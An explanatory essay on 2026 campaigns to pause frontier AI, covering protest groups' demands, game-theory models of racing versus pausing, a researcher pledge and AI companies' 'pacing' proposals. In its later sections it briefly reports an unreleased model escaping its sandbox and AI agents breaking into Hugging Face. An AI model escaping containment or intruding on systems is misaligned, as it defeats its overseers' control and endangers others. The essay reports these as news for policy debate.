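Sloan is right that someone can accept the demand without accepting Trazzi's forecast, though he goes too far when he says that not even the keenest supporter of faster development disputes his description of AI. Similarly, a reader of *You should come to the AI protest* was happy to march for the conditional promise without sharing many of the values of the groups taking part. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy", a joking name for people worried about AI risk, and half from groups opposed to data centres. A longer list of demands would have given each half something to object to.

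### Why not wait?

Many people who favour a pause in principle would rather pause later. They reason that a later pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with, that political support for pausing will run out if activists use it now, and that models aren't dangerous yet. Grace argues against all of this in *AI pause*, and Trazzi replied that he agreed with the whole essay.

She thinks that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment stopping becomes necessary, because a pause takes time to arrange and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because governments would have built the machinery and the public would have seen that it was possible. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, and waiting until everyone is sure would mean starting far too late.

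Her readers disagreed most about whether an early pause would be useful practice for a later one. One argued that the Covid-19 restrictions of 2020 may have left people less willing to accept such measures next time. Another replied that a pause in AI research would disrupt hardly anyone's life, unlike lockdowns, which affected nearly everyone. A third saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely, since a pause that achieved little, or that let China catch up, could discredit the idea.

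They also disagreed about how long a pause would take to arrange. One reader thought the American government could stop domestic development very quickly after a frightening incident, and cited its controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence. Another expected years of public persuasion and failed negotiations, then an agreement that would take effect two years after it was signed. Both could be right, because the controls restricted who could use a model, while a treaty would have to restrict what anyone could build. If the slower estimate is closer, even people who think today's models are safe have a strong reason to start work on a pause early.

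### A worked example

A simple game shows when a promise to pause would hold. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for A, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if racing alone is worth 4 | A's payoff if racing alone is worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
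| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | Pause | 3 | 3 |
| Pause | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Pause | 4 | 2.5 |

#### When racing alone is worth 4

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused.

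Promises to pause don't help without enforcement. After both companies have promised, A can still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by training in secret, and B knows this.

Suppose B catches A cheating with probability *d* and then goes back to racing, which leaves A with 2. A's expected payoff is 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d* if it cheats and 3 if it keeps its promise. A does better by keeping its promise when 4 − 2*d* < 3, or *d* > 1/2, so B can deter cheating by catching more than half of violations, even if it misses some.

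This partly answers an objection from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even if governments could reliably detect cheating, those that complied would have no way to enforce the pause on a large and powerful country. In the example, the complying side doesn't need one, because the only punishment is that it starts racing again, which it can do without the cheat's consent.

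The punishment works only if the honest side can still catch up. If A's secret training gives it a lead that makes being caught worth 2.5 instead of 2, *d* must be more than two thirds to deter A. If the lead makes being caught worth 3, even certain detection gives A no reason to be honest. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating early as well as often, and whether they could depends on the chips, the data centres and the inspectors' access to them.

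#### When racing alone is worth 2.5

Now suppose that winning the race is worth less, perhaps because the winner might lose control of the AI it has built. If B pauses, A now does better to pause too, because pausing gives it 3 and racing gives it 2.5, but if B races, A still does better to race. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B pauses. Pausing gives A an expected 3*p*, and racing gives it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so each company will pause if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do so.

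Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to superintelligence is what game theorists call a trust dilemma, because both sides would rather cooperate but each does better to race if the other does. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone if both cooperate or if both race, so the game has two Nash equilibria. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which two states choose between racing and pausing, and the costs of winning can exceed the benefits. In this model, a state that cares only about itself will choose a moratorium under some conditions.

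A public promise helps far more in this second game. It can change what B believes about A, even though it can't change what A gains by cheating, and a company that is 70% confident in its rival needs only a little more reassurance. The group's demand for public commitments makes most sense if the leaders of the companies and countries already think that winning would be nearly as bad as losing. If they still think winning is worth 4, the group needs inspections and a credible threat to resume, which are better set out in a treaty than in a chief executive's statement. Katzke and Futerman are less hopeful about treaties in that case, because they think no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

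At the November protest, Zack M. Davis warned about slowing down alone, which has a payoff of 0 in both games. A sign there, quoted by Skai.gr, said that nobody wins in a race towards the cliff. Anyone who believes that will value racing alone at well below 3.

### What the example leaves out

The race has more than two competitors. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four pause is only about 41%. To be 80% sure that all four will pause, the company would have to be about 95% sure of each. Amodei's remark about a race with only Hassabis in it makes sense because every additional competitor makes trust harder.

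The example also treats the race as a single decision. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with many rounds, in which unsafe development always has the higher payoff within a round. A player who develops unsafely gets 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player is careful, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other is not. But the risk of disaster builds up over the rounds. Over the whole game, two players who are always careful get 59 each, while two who always develop unsafely get 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both are therefore worse off developing unsafely if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. A company that judges each new model separately could miss this, because every step looks worthwhile.

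If superintelligence kills everyone, that includes the people at the company that paused, so pausing alone would be worth even less than it seems. Racing together would also be worth less. If the payoff for both racing fell from 2 to 1 in the second game and nothing else changed, each side would need to be only 67% confident that the other would pause, rather than 80%. A lower payoff for pausing alone would raise the required confidence again. The 80% figure therefore illustrates the argument and is not an estimate of how much trust a real agreement would need.

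Some of the people in charge may also not prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. A reader of *An easy coordination problem* imagined Anthropic and OpenAI choosing between half the world's resources each and a gamble in which each has a 49% chance of taking everything and there is a 2% chance that the world ends. Someone ambitious enough might prefer the gamble. The rest of humanity would not, but the payoff table leaves out their interests. The marchers are trying to make the decision-makers consider those interests by making it embarrassing to refuse to promise to join a pause.

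### A pledge for researchers

The organisers ask chief executives to make the promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, would ask their employees instead. Each researcher would agree to stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab signed the same statement. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the frontier labs.

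Walking away could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety research. Synthetic biologists inspired the idea when they decided to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

Like the self-ratifying promise, this pledge takes effect only when enough people have signed, so no one has to go first. Unlike that promise, it states a minimum length. Trazzi wants chief executives to promise in public so that others can hold them to it, but the researchers would sign with their real names on a website that kept the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, the site would publish only a running count for each lab, with the labs' names hidden, so that an employee could sign without being the only one at the office known to have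 done so.

The risks for an employee are more personal than those for a company. A researcher who walks out could be fired, and a fired researcher on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs. The proposal also doesn't fully solve the problem of checking that someone works at a lab without the employer finding out. It recommends starting with an anonymous survey to see whether researchers would accept any version of the pledge.

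The pledge might be useful even if it never took effect. Several hundred signatures from researchers willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. If hardly anyone signed, according to the proposal, that would weaken the argument that the industry can regulate itself. That inference is shaky, because people might refuse to sign out of fear for their visas rather than because they oppose a pause.

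Smaller signs of the same approach appear around Stop the AI Race. *You should come to the AI protest* advised lab employees to agree to attend if ten colleagues did, so that no one would stand out. Trazzi said he knew of at least one employee trying to start a union and of groups looking for ways for employees to work together anonymously, and he offered to help.

The researchers' bargaining power may not last. One reader of the proposal argued that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on the researchers who strike, and another participant in the discussion accepted that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. A strike would slow research less as AI becomes able to do more of it, and by June, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

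## Protesters who want AI stopped for good, or oppose it for other reasons

Many people who protest outside OpenAI and Anthropic would still have a grievance if every company accepted Trazzi's demand. Stop AI wants governments to destroy the most capable existing models. Other groups object to what companies do with today's AI, where they build data centres, or who pays for them.

### Stop AI's case for a permanent ban

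Stop AI argues that nobody can ever show that an AI smarter than people is safe. In its view, experiments only show how a system behaves during testing, so they can't rule out that it will someday pursue a goal that leads to human extinction. Because extinction is irreversible, Stop AI puts the burden of proof on developers and concludes that nobody should ever build such a system. It doesn't think a pause would be enough, because a pause ends when somebody decides that it is safe to continue, and it believes no evidence could justify that decision.

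The premise is true, but it is also true of vaccines and power stations. People accept those without proof of permanent safety because the harm they could do is limited. The argument therefore depends on how likely extinction is, as well as on the lack of proof. A more convincing version is that developers shouldn't go ahead if they can't yet estimate the risk and a mistake would be permanent. That version supports a long pause better than a permanent ban, because knowledge can improve.

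In its full proposal, from around 2025, Stop AI calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models and destroy any that match or exceed GPT-4. The proposal would first ban every model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, about the amount used to train GPT-4. It would then lower the limit to 10^12, ten trillion times lower, in case better methods allow powerful models to be trained with less computation.

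The group says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI, but the lower limit would come close. The group compares the limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This confuses speed with quantity, because Watson's 80 teraflops measures calculations per second, while a training limit counts total calculations. A modern graphics chip can do 10^12 calculations in a fraction of a second, so the limit would outlaw almost every neural network in use, including those that help doctors read scans.

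Stop AI also demands a ban on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a right for each profession to vote to keep AI out of its work. It wants a federal agency whose members must believe that a superintelligence cannot be controlled. This condition would help make the ban permanent, since nobody open to lifting it could join.

Unlike Trazzi, Stop AI wants the United States to stop first, without waiting for China to agree. It notes that the leading companies are American. It plans to draw 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. It would accept a conditional pause only as a step toward stopping AI for good.

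### Irreplaceable's freeze

Irreplaceable, the non-profit behind the October walkout, wants a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules, KQED reports. It says AI is taking jobs, making children less safe and raising electricity bills, and it accuses technology executives of openly building a "doomsday machine". For the walkout, Irreplaceable collected warnings from people inside AI companies, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

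The group wants public control over how and where companies use AI ("a say"), an economy that works for everyone ("a stake"), and a halt to systems that threaten humanity's existence ("a slowdown"). It does not want to abolish AI, which it hopes will speed up science and expand people's creativity.

Federal law would meet Irreplaceable's demand, but the timetable is slow for a campaign whose slogan is "Freeze AI Now". Its *Our Plan* has the coalition agree on a federal agenda in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and lobby a new president and Congress in 2029, with binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. The plan gives no date for the freeze itself. Anyone who agrees with the companies that they are close to automating AI research would worry that the rules will come too late.

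A conditional pause would bring a freeze but not the rules. Congress could impose both, but only on companies under its jurisdiction, so an American freeze would be unilateral unless China joined it.

### QuitGPT's boycott

The QuitGPT boycott began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Its organisers set out their terms in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information safely. OpenAI's executives must commit to ending donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company must refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. QuitGPT will end the boycott only when it can verify both.

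"We are not an anti-AI movement," QuitGPT's organisers said. Meeting their terms would not require OpenAI to stop training stronger models, and a pause would not resolve any of their complaints if OpenAI kept selling its existing models to the Pentagon.

The campaign's organisers estimate that they directly caused a little over 200,000 ChatGPT cancellations, although Psst.org introduces the campaign as having moved over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. The organisers' larger figure, four and a half million, counts people who joined through social media or the petition. An earlier total of 2.5 million, in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, included people who had only shared news of the boycott.

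A boycott of one company can also work against a pause. The Irish Examiner opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* encourages readers to switch by telling them that the alternatives are "just as good or even better". Someone who moves from ChatGPT to another company's chatbot punishes OpenAI but may pay one of its rivals in the race. QuitGPT answers that if it can hurt ChatGPT, every other big company will know that it could be next.

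QuitGPT's allies sometimes want more than it does. QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC and SunriseNYC sent out the invitation to the May block party in New York, which called for closing OpenAI "for GOOD". QuitGPT's boycott would end if OpenAI accepted its terms, but anyone who came because they wanted OpenAI closed would still have reason to protest.

### The campaign against the share sales

The groups that opposed Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, were mainly worried about pensions. Many retirement accounts hold index funds, which have to buy shares in every company on a list, including any newly added to it. One of the groups, Stop Funding Billionaires, warned that early investors could cash out while workers' savings in slower-moving funds took any losses (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*).

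James Inniss of New York Communities for Change distinguished this danger from the one Trazzi talks about. Outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York on 19 November, he said that Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as calling AI a worse bubble than the pre-2008 housing bubble.

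Stop Funding Billionaires' petition, *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, asked banks, big investors and the managers of public funds to boycott the sale, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and promise not to rescue AI companies with public or retirement money. Its sponsors included Climate Defenders and the American Association of University Professors. The first demand failed when the shares began trading, but investors could still grant the other two.

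Blocking one share sale would do little to protect savers. If Anthropic made up 2% of an index fund and lost half its value, the fund would lose 1%. But if the 40% of the American stock market that depends on expectations about AI fell by half, the fund would lose 20%, even if it held no Anthropic shares.

A pause could itself cause such a fall, because investors bought shares expecting stronger models. The halt to AI investment that the petition demands could also cause one. The campaigners might reply that a bubble does less damage the sooner it bursts, but savers would still take losses they hoped to avoid.

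The two campaigns share an interest in how the companies raise money. Trazzi had pointed out that investors who expect growth make it harder for a chief executive to pause. Less investment would also leave the companies less to spend on training. Planet Over Profit's *STOP THE TECH OLIGARCHS*, a call to join the Nasdaq protest, included "Freeze AI" in the event's title. One speaker at the protest, Bryce Rogers of Resisting Automated Disempowerment, was less concerned with pensions than with how little the public knew about the risks of Anthropic's technology, and he wanted more regulation and transparency.

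### Data centres, jobs and government contracts

Climate groups object to the data centres that AI runs in. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reports that as action on climate change stalled, the movement regained momentum through local fights against data centres that use a lot of power. The organisers of New York's *Unplug AI Week of Action* in September blamed data centres for higher energy bills, depleted water supplies and demand for fossil fuels. They said the boom was keeping open gas plants that should have closed years ago. They wanted a moratorium on building data centres, and at Google's offices they also planned to call for a moratorium on the use of AI in schools.

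Other complaints are about how AI is already used. Brandon Cuicchi of ACT UP New York, a group that grew out of AIDS activism, told the Nasdaq rally that hospitals were cutting staff and trying to replace them with AI. He also objected to AI deciding patients' treatment. Stopping the development of new models would not bring those staff back, and hospitals could still buy existing models.

The same is true of military and immigration contracts. *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026) reports that Aber Kawas, a newly elected New York state senator, spoke about the part she believed Anthropic's AI had played in killing schoolchildren in the first strike of the Iran war. The American military did use Claude in the war, but Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, it had in that strike. Either way, the objection is to the use of a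 model that already exists, so only ending the contract or banning such uses would meet it. Schools Drop ICE, a partner in the October walkout, is named after the federal agency that enforces immigration law, and a pause in training would not stop that agency from using the AI it already has.

### Three meanings of "end AI expansion"

Calls to "freeze AI" or "end AI expansion" can mean fewer data centres, less use of AI, or no models stronger than today's. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others.

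During a pause on stronger models, AI use could keep growing for years, as Sloan expects, while businesses absorb the models they already have. Suppose a company uses 40% of its computing power to train frontier models and 60% to serve customers. If it stops training, it can serve two thirds more customers before it needs another data centre. If use doubles every year, it will use up that extra capacity in about nine months.

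A moratorium on data centres would not necessarily stop companies from developing stronger models. A company could limit its customers' use and give more of its computing power to training, or build data centres in a country without a moratorium. Even if people used AI less, investors could still fund new models as long as they expected customers to return.

| Demand | Who makes it | What a conditional pause would do |
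|---|---|---|
| Never build smarter-than-human AI | Stop AI | Meet it only while the pause lasted |
| Destroy existing general-purpose models | Stop AI | Nothing, since they would stay in use |
| Freeze development until Congress sets rules | Irreplaceable | Start a freeze, but set no rules |
| Give the public a say over how companies use AI | Irreplaceable | Nothing |
| End political donations, and refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | QuitGPT | Nothing |
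| Keep public and retirement money out of AI | Stop Funding Billionaires and its allies | Nothing directly, though share prices might fall |
| Stop building data centres | Unplug AI organisers | Reduce the need for them at first, unless use kept growing |
| Stop replacing hospital staff with AI | ACT UP New York | Nothing |

### One demand or many

Organisers disagree about whether to bring all these complaints together. Irreplaceable thinks the industry is counting on the public's anger staying fragmented. It wants to unite workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations. Before a sit-in at OpenAI, a Stop AI organiser similarly argued in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side", but that stopping AI would take many concerned communities acting together.

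A broad alliance can reach people who would never attend a march about extinction. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. The declaration, which Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. But this is only one of its many principles, so a company could install an off-switch, describe its products honestly and claim to have met much of the declaration while continuing to race.

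QuitGPT's organisers favour a narrow campaign. They cite the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who says the most effective consumer boycotts are "narrow" and "easy". The Irish Examiner piece gives the examples of the Nestlé boycott in 1977 and the Bud Light boycott in 2023, which both had a clear target and plenty of substitutes. A single achievable demand also drew Sloan to the July march.

The organisers of the proposed march against superintelligence have also settled on one demand, an international treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will set a date for the march only if 100,000 people pledge to come. If too few do, the organisers will try something else.

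A broad alliance can also put people off if it leans to one side politically. At the Nasdaq, Kawas described AI companies as among the biggest enemies of progressives, which gives a conservative who fears superintelligence little reason to join. One reader of the QuitGPT interview disliked Trump but still thought that making the issue about him looked biased. But the organisers said that high-school students from a conservative town in Minnesota had asked to help.

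#### The nuclear freeze

Both Irreplaceable and the journalist Garrison Lovely take the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as a model. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments about a single weapon or asked their own country to disarm alone. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, counts among the plan's strengths that it was simple, ambitious and applied to both countries, but credits President Ronald Reagan's militarism with inspiring an unusually wide alliance. Retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and campaigners for balanced budgets all supported the freeze. In its first test, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts districts that Reagan carried approved it. In June 1982 about a million people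 marched to Central Park in New York.

The freeze drew many kinds of supporter behind one demand, so organisers don't always have to choose between a clear demand and a large following. Activists in Europe tried the same approach in November 2026. Turki (2026), in *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*, describes strikingly diverse groups that all demanded a moratorium on new large data centres.

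Stop the AI Race's demand is closer to Forsberg's than Irreplaceable's three aims are, because it is a single request that binds both sides. But a nuclear freeze would have given each of Forsberg's supporters some of what they wanted, such as fewer weapons for pacifists and lower spending for budget campaigners. A pause on frontier models would give much less to a nurse whose hospital is replacing staff with today's AI. Nurses may still march for it, but mostly to support other people's goals, or in the hope that those people will later support theirs.

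#### Ways to combine them

Humans in Control, another partner in the walkout, tries to attract a wide public by campaigning across party lines on the principles that AI should help people instead of replacing them, that companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI they can't control. Its final goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build such AI, which it calls its "north star" in its announcement. A nurse and someone afraid of extinction could both support these principles, but the agreement would give only the second what they most wanted.

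*OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, a proposal for people with different worries about AI safety, would let each petition signatory choose what OpenAI must do to end their boycott, so they wouldn't have to agree on a common list. OpenAI would also learn how many customers each concession would win back. If 60 of every 100 signatories wanted an end to political donations and 40 wanted a pause, OpenAI could stop the donations, win back those 60 and continue training.

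## The AI companies' case for slowing down only together

Unlike most of those demands, Trazzi's would affect OpenAI's and Anthropic's research, but the companies' leaders share much of the worry behind it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that AI has to advance more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed the need for this with White House officials. Both companies continue to train stronger models. Their leaders argue that a cautious company that stopped alone would lose its influence over how AI develops and leave the lead to others.

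The AI companies usually speak of "pacing" AI instead of pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the word to mean building AI at a rate that gives companies time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He adds that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has likewise said pacing doesn't mean an end to innovation. A company can therefore strongly support pacing and still refuse a pause.

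### The argument against stopping alone

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that powerful AI will exist even if one company declines to build it, because many other companies and countries can. In his view, how dangerous it is depends on how carefully its developers train it, examine its internal workings and hold it back when something seems wrong. He adds that a company at the frontier can change how its rivals do these things by showing that careful development is also profitable, and that if it drops out, its rivals will continue without that example.

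Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A possible example of the race is Anthropic's promise in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The White House's accord with AI companies, signed later that month, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But several companies had suffered security incidents over the summer, so the government had other reasons to want outside evaluators.

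Amodei acknowledges that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, but that staying ahead makes the whole field move faster. He says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If that is right, Anthropic could fall some way behind without losing all its influence. The case against stopping alone then depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose from a given delay, which is hard to measure.

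Any frontier company can make the same argument. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each believe they are the most careful, each has a reason to stay ahead of the other two, and together they produce the race they call dangerous. Umoh makes a similar observation in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* about executives who say AI could be catastrophic while they compete to make it more powerful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, after two profitable quarters and before a share sale. He also objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

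Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, see some good in the competition. They write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". On that view, if a careful company gave up competing, it would leave control of AI in fewer hands.

These are arguments against a unilateral pause, which Trazzi did not ask for in March. A company that stops only when all its major rivals stop keeps its position relative to them, and in the worked game it loses little by promising to do so. A company that refuses to make that promise needs other reasons. Amodei's are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. China's participation in a pause would partly address the first, but the other two are reasons to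 continue even if everyone else were willing to stop. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

### What they said between January and June

Demis Hassabis was the first of the chief executives to come close to the protesters' demand. By the organisers' account, he said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were racing, but he was less hopeful in what he published that month. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that anyone with enough data and computing power would arrive at it. He expected authoritarian countries to keep going even if companies in democratic countries all stopped, and he saw no way to persuade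 them to stop. By September he was proposing that companies in democratic countries slow down and that the United States seek China's cooperation.

In February Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy required it to stop building stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, even if its rivals carried on. Anthropic later said it "expects" it would slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This is closer to the promise the marchers wanted, because it is conditional on the other developers, but it is weaker than the old policy. Trazzi objected that it is only an expectation, and it also does not call for a pause if Anthropic's safeguards fail while OpenAI is still training.

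On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Four days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published their own plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that they called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. In October 2025 OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In the new plan, they expected AI to be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, working with people.

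### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of several AI companies asked for a way to slow down in a joint statement on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the statement, which is a few sentences long. The signatories hope that AI could make the world dramatically better, but warn that automated research might push its abilities beyond anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

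By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, but Mowshowitz does not name him or Hassabis among the leading signatories. Mowshowitz calls xAI's absence conspicuous.

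In figures that Mowshowitz quotes, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures by the evening of 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares understate support among the people who build the models, because the employee counts include staff in sales, law and other departments. The 96% who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since most of them may not have heard of the statement on its first day.

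#### Why it asks for tools and not a pause

Because the statement called for tools, it could attract people who disagreed about when to use them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed because coordination might become necessary and would take preparation. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed despite not being "in favor of stopping", and would probably have refused if the statement had demanded a pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted to be able to arrange an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban at short notice, and might have refused to sign if the statement had ruled out a pause.

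The signatories also write that the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist yet. Governments can't order every company to halve its speed without an agreed way to measure it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the available methods were poor. He still wanted work on better methods to start at once, since there would be no time to develop them in an emergency.

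One signatory, Xerxes, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, argued that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will continue to when it matters. Stop AI concludes from much the same premise that nobody should ever build an AI smarter than people. Xerxes instead wants the option of a coordinated slowdown until the tests improve, which assumes that they can.

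#### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, whose institute belonged to the coalition behind the March protest, thought the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too mild. He agreed with its warning about automated research but disliked its opening about a better future that is "not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might make possible.

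Soares disagrees more deeply with the statement about what the extra time is for. It mentions security measures and stronger oversight, but he thinks neither would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. He would deal with that risk "by just not going there". Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the vague wording, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less senior signatories. However, the vagueness also lets an executive sign and later say that any slowdown the protesters propose is not the kind they endorsed.

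### The autumn: halts at OpenAI and a plan from Anthropic

OpenAI stopped some of its work alone while the companies were asking for help to slow down together. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) added that the company was also slowing its releases. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had halted training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent got out of a training sandbox.

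At a staff meeting that month, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a background of public warnings, resignations and security incidents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training might therefore be convenient for OpenAI, because it could use the chips to serve customers instead, though the safety concern could still be valid. Altman told Fortune that companies should put egos and competition aside, and hinted that a joint plan might come soon, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

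Amodei published his own plan that weekend. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He still thinks a pause made little sense when the Future of Life Institute proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to make later ones safe, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of safety research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

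His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one.

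Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give companies this time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front, so the plan is more attractive to a leader than to a company that hopes to catch up. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk nevertheless both responded favourably.

The companies had asked for help from a government that had little interest in slowing down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. According to Axios, he said that the Chinese wouldn't pause and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead. If Washington keeps to that position, a company that has promised to slow down only if every major developer does, including China's, may never have to do so.

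### Agreed limits on how capable AI can become

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

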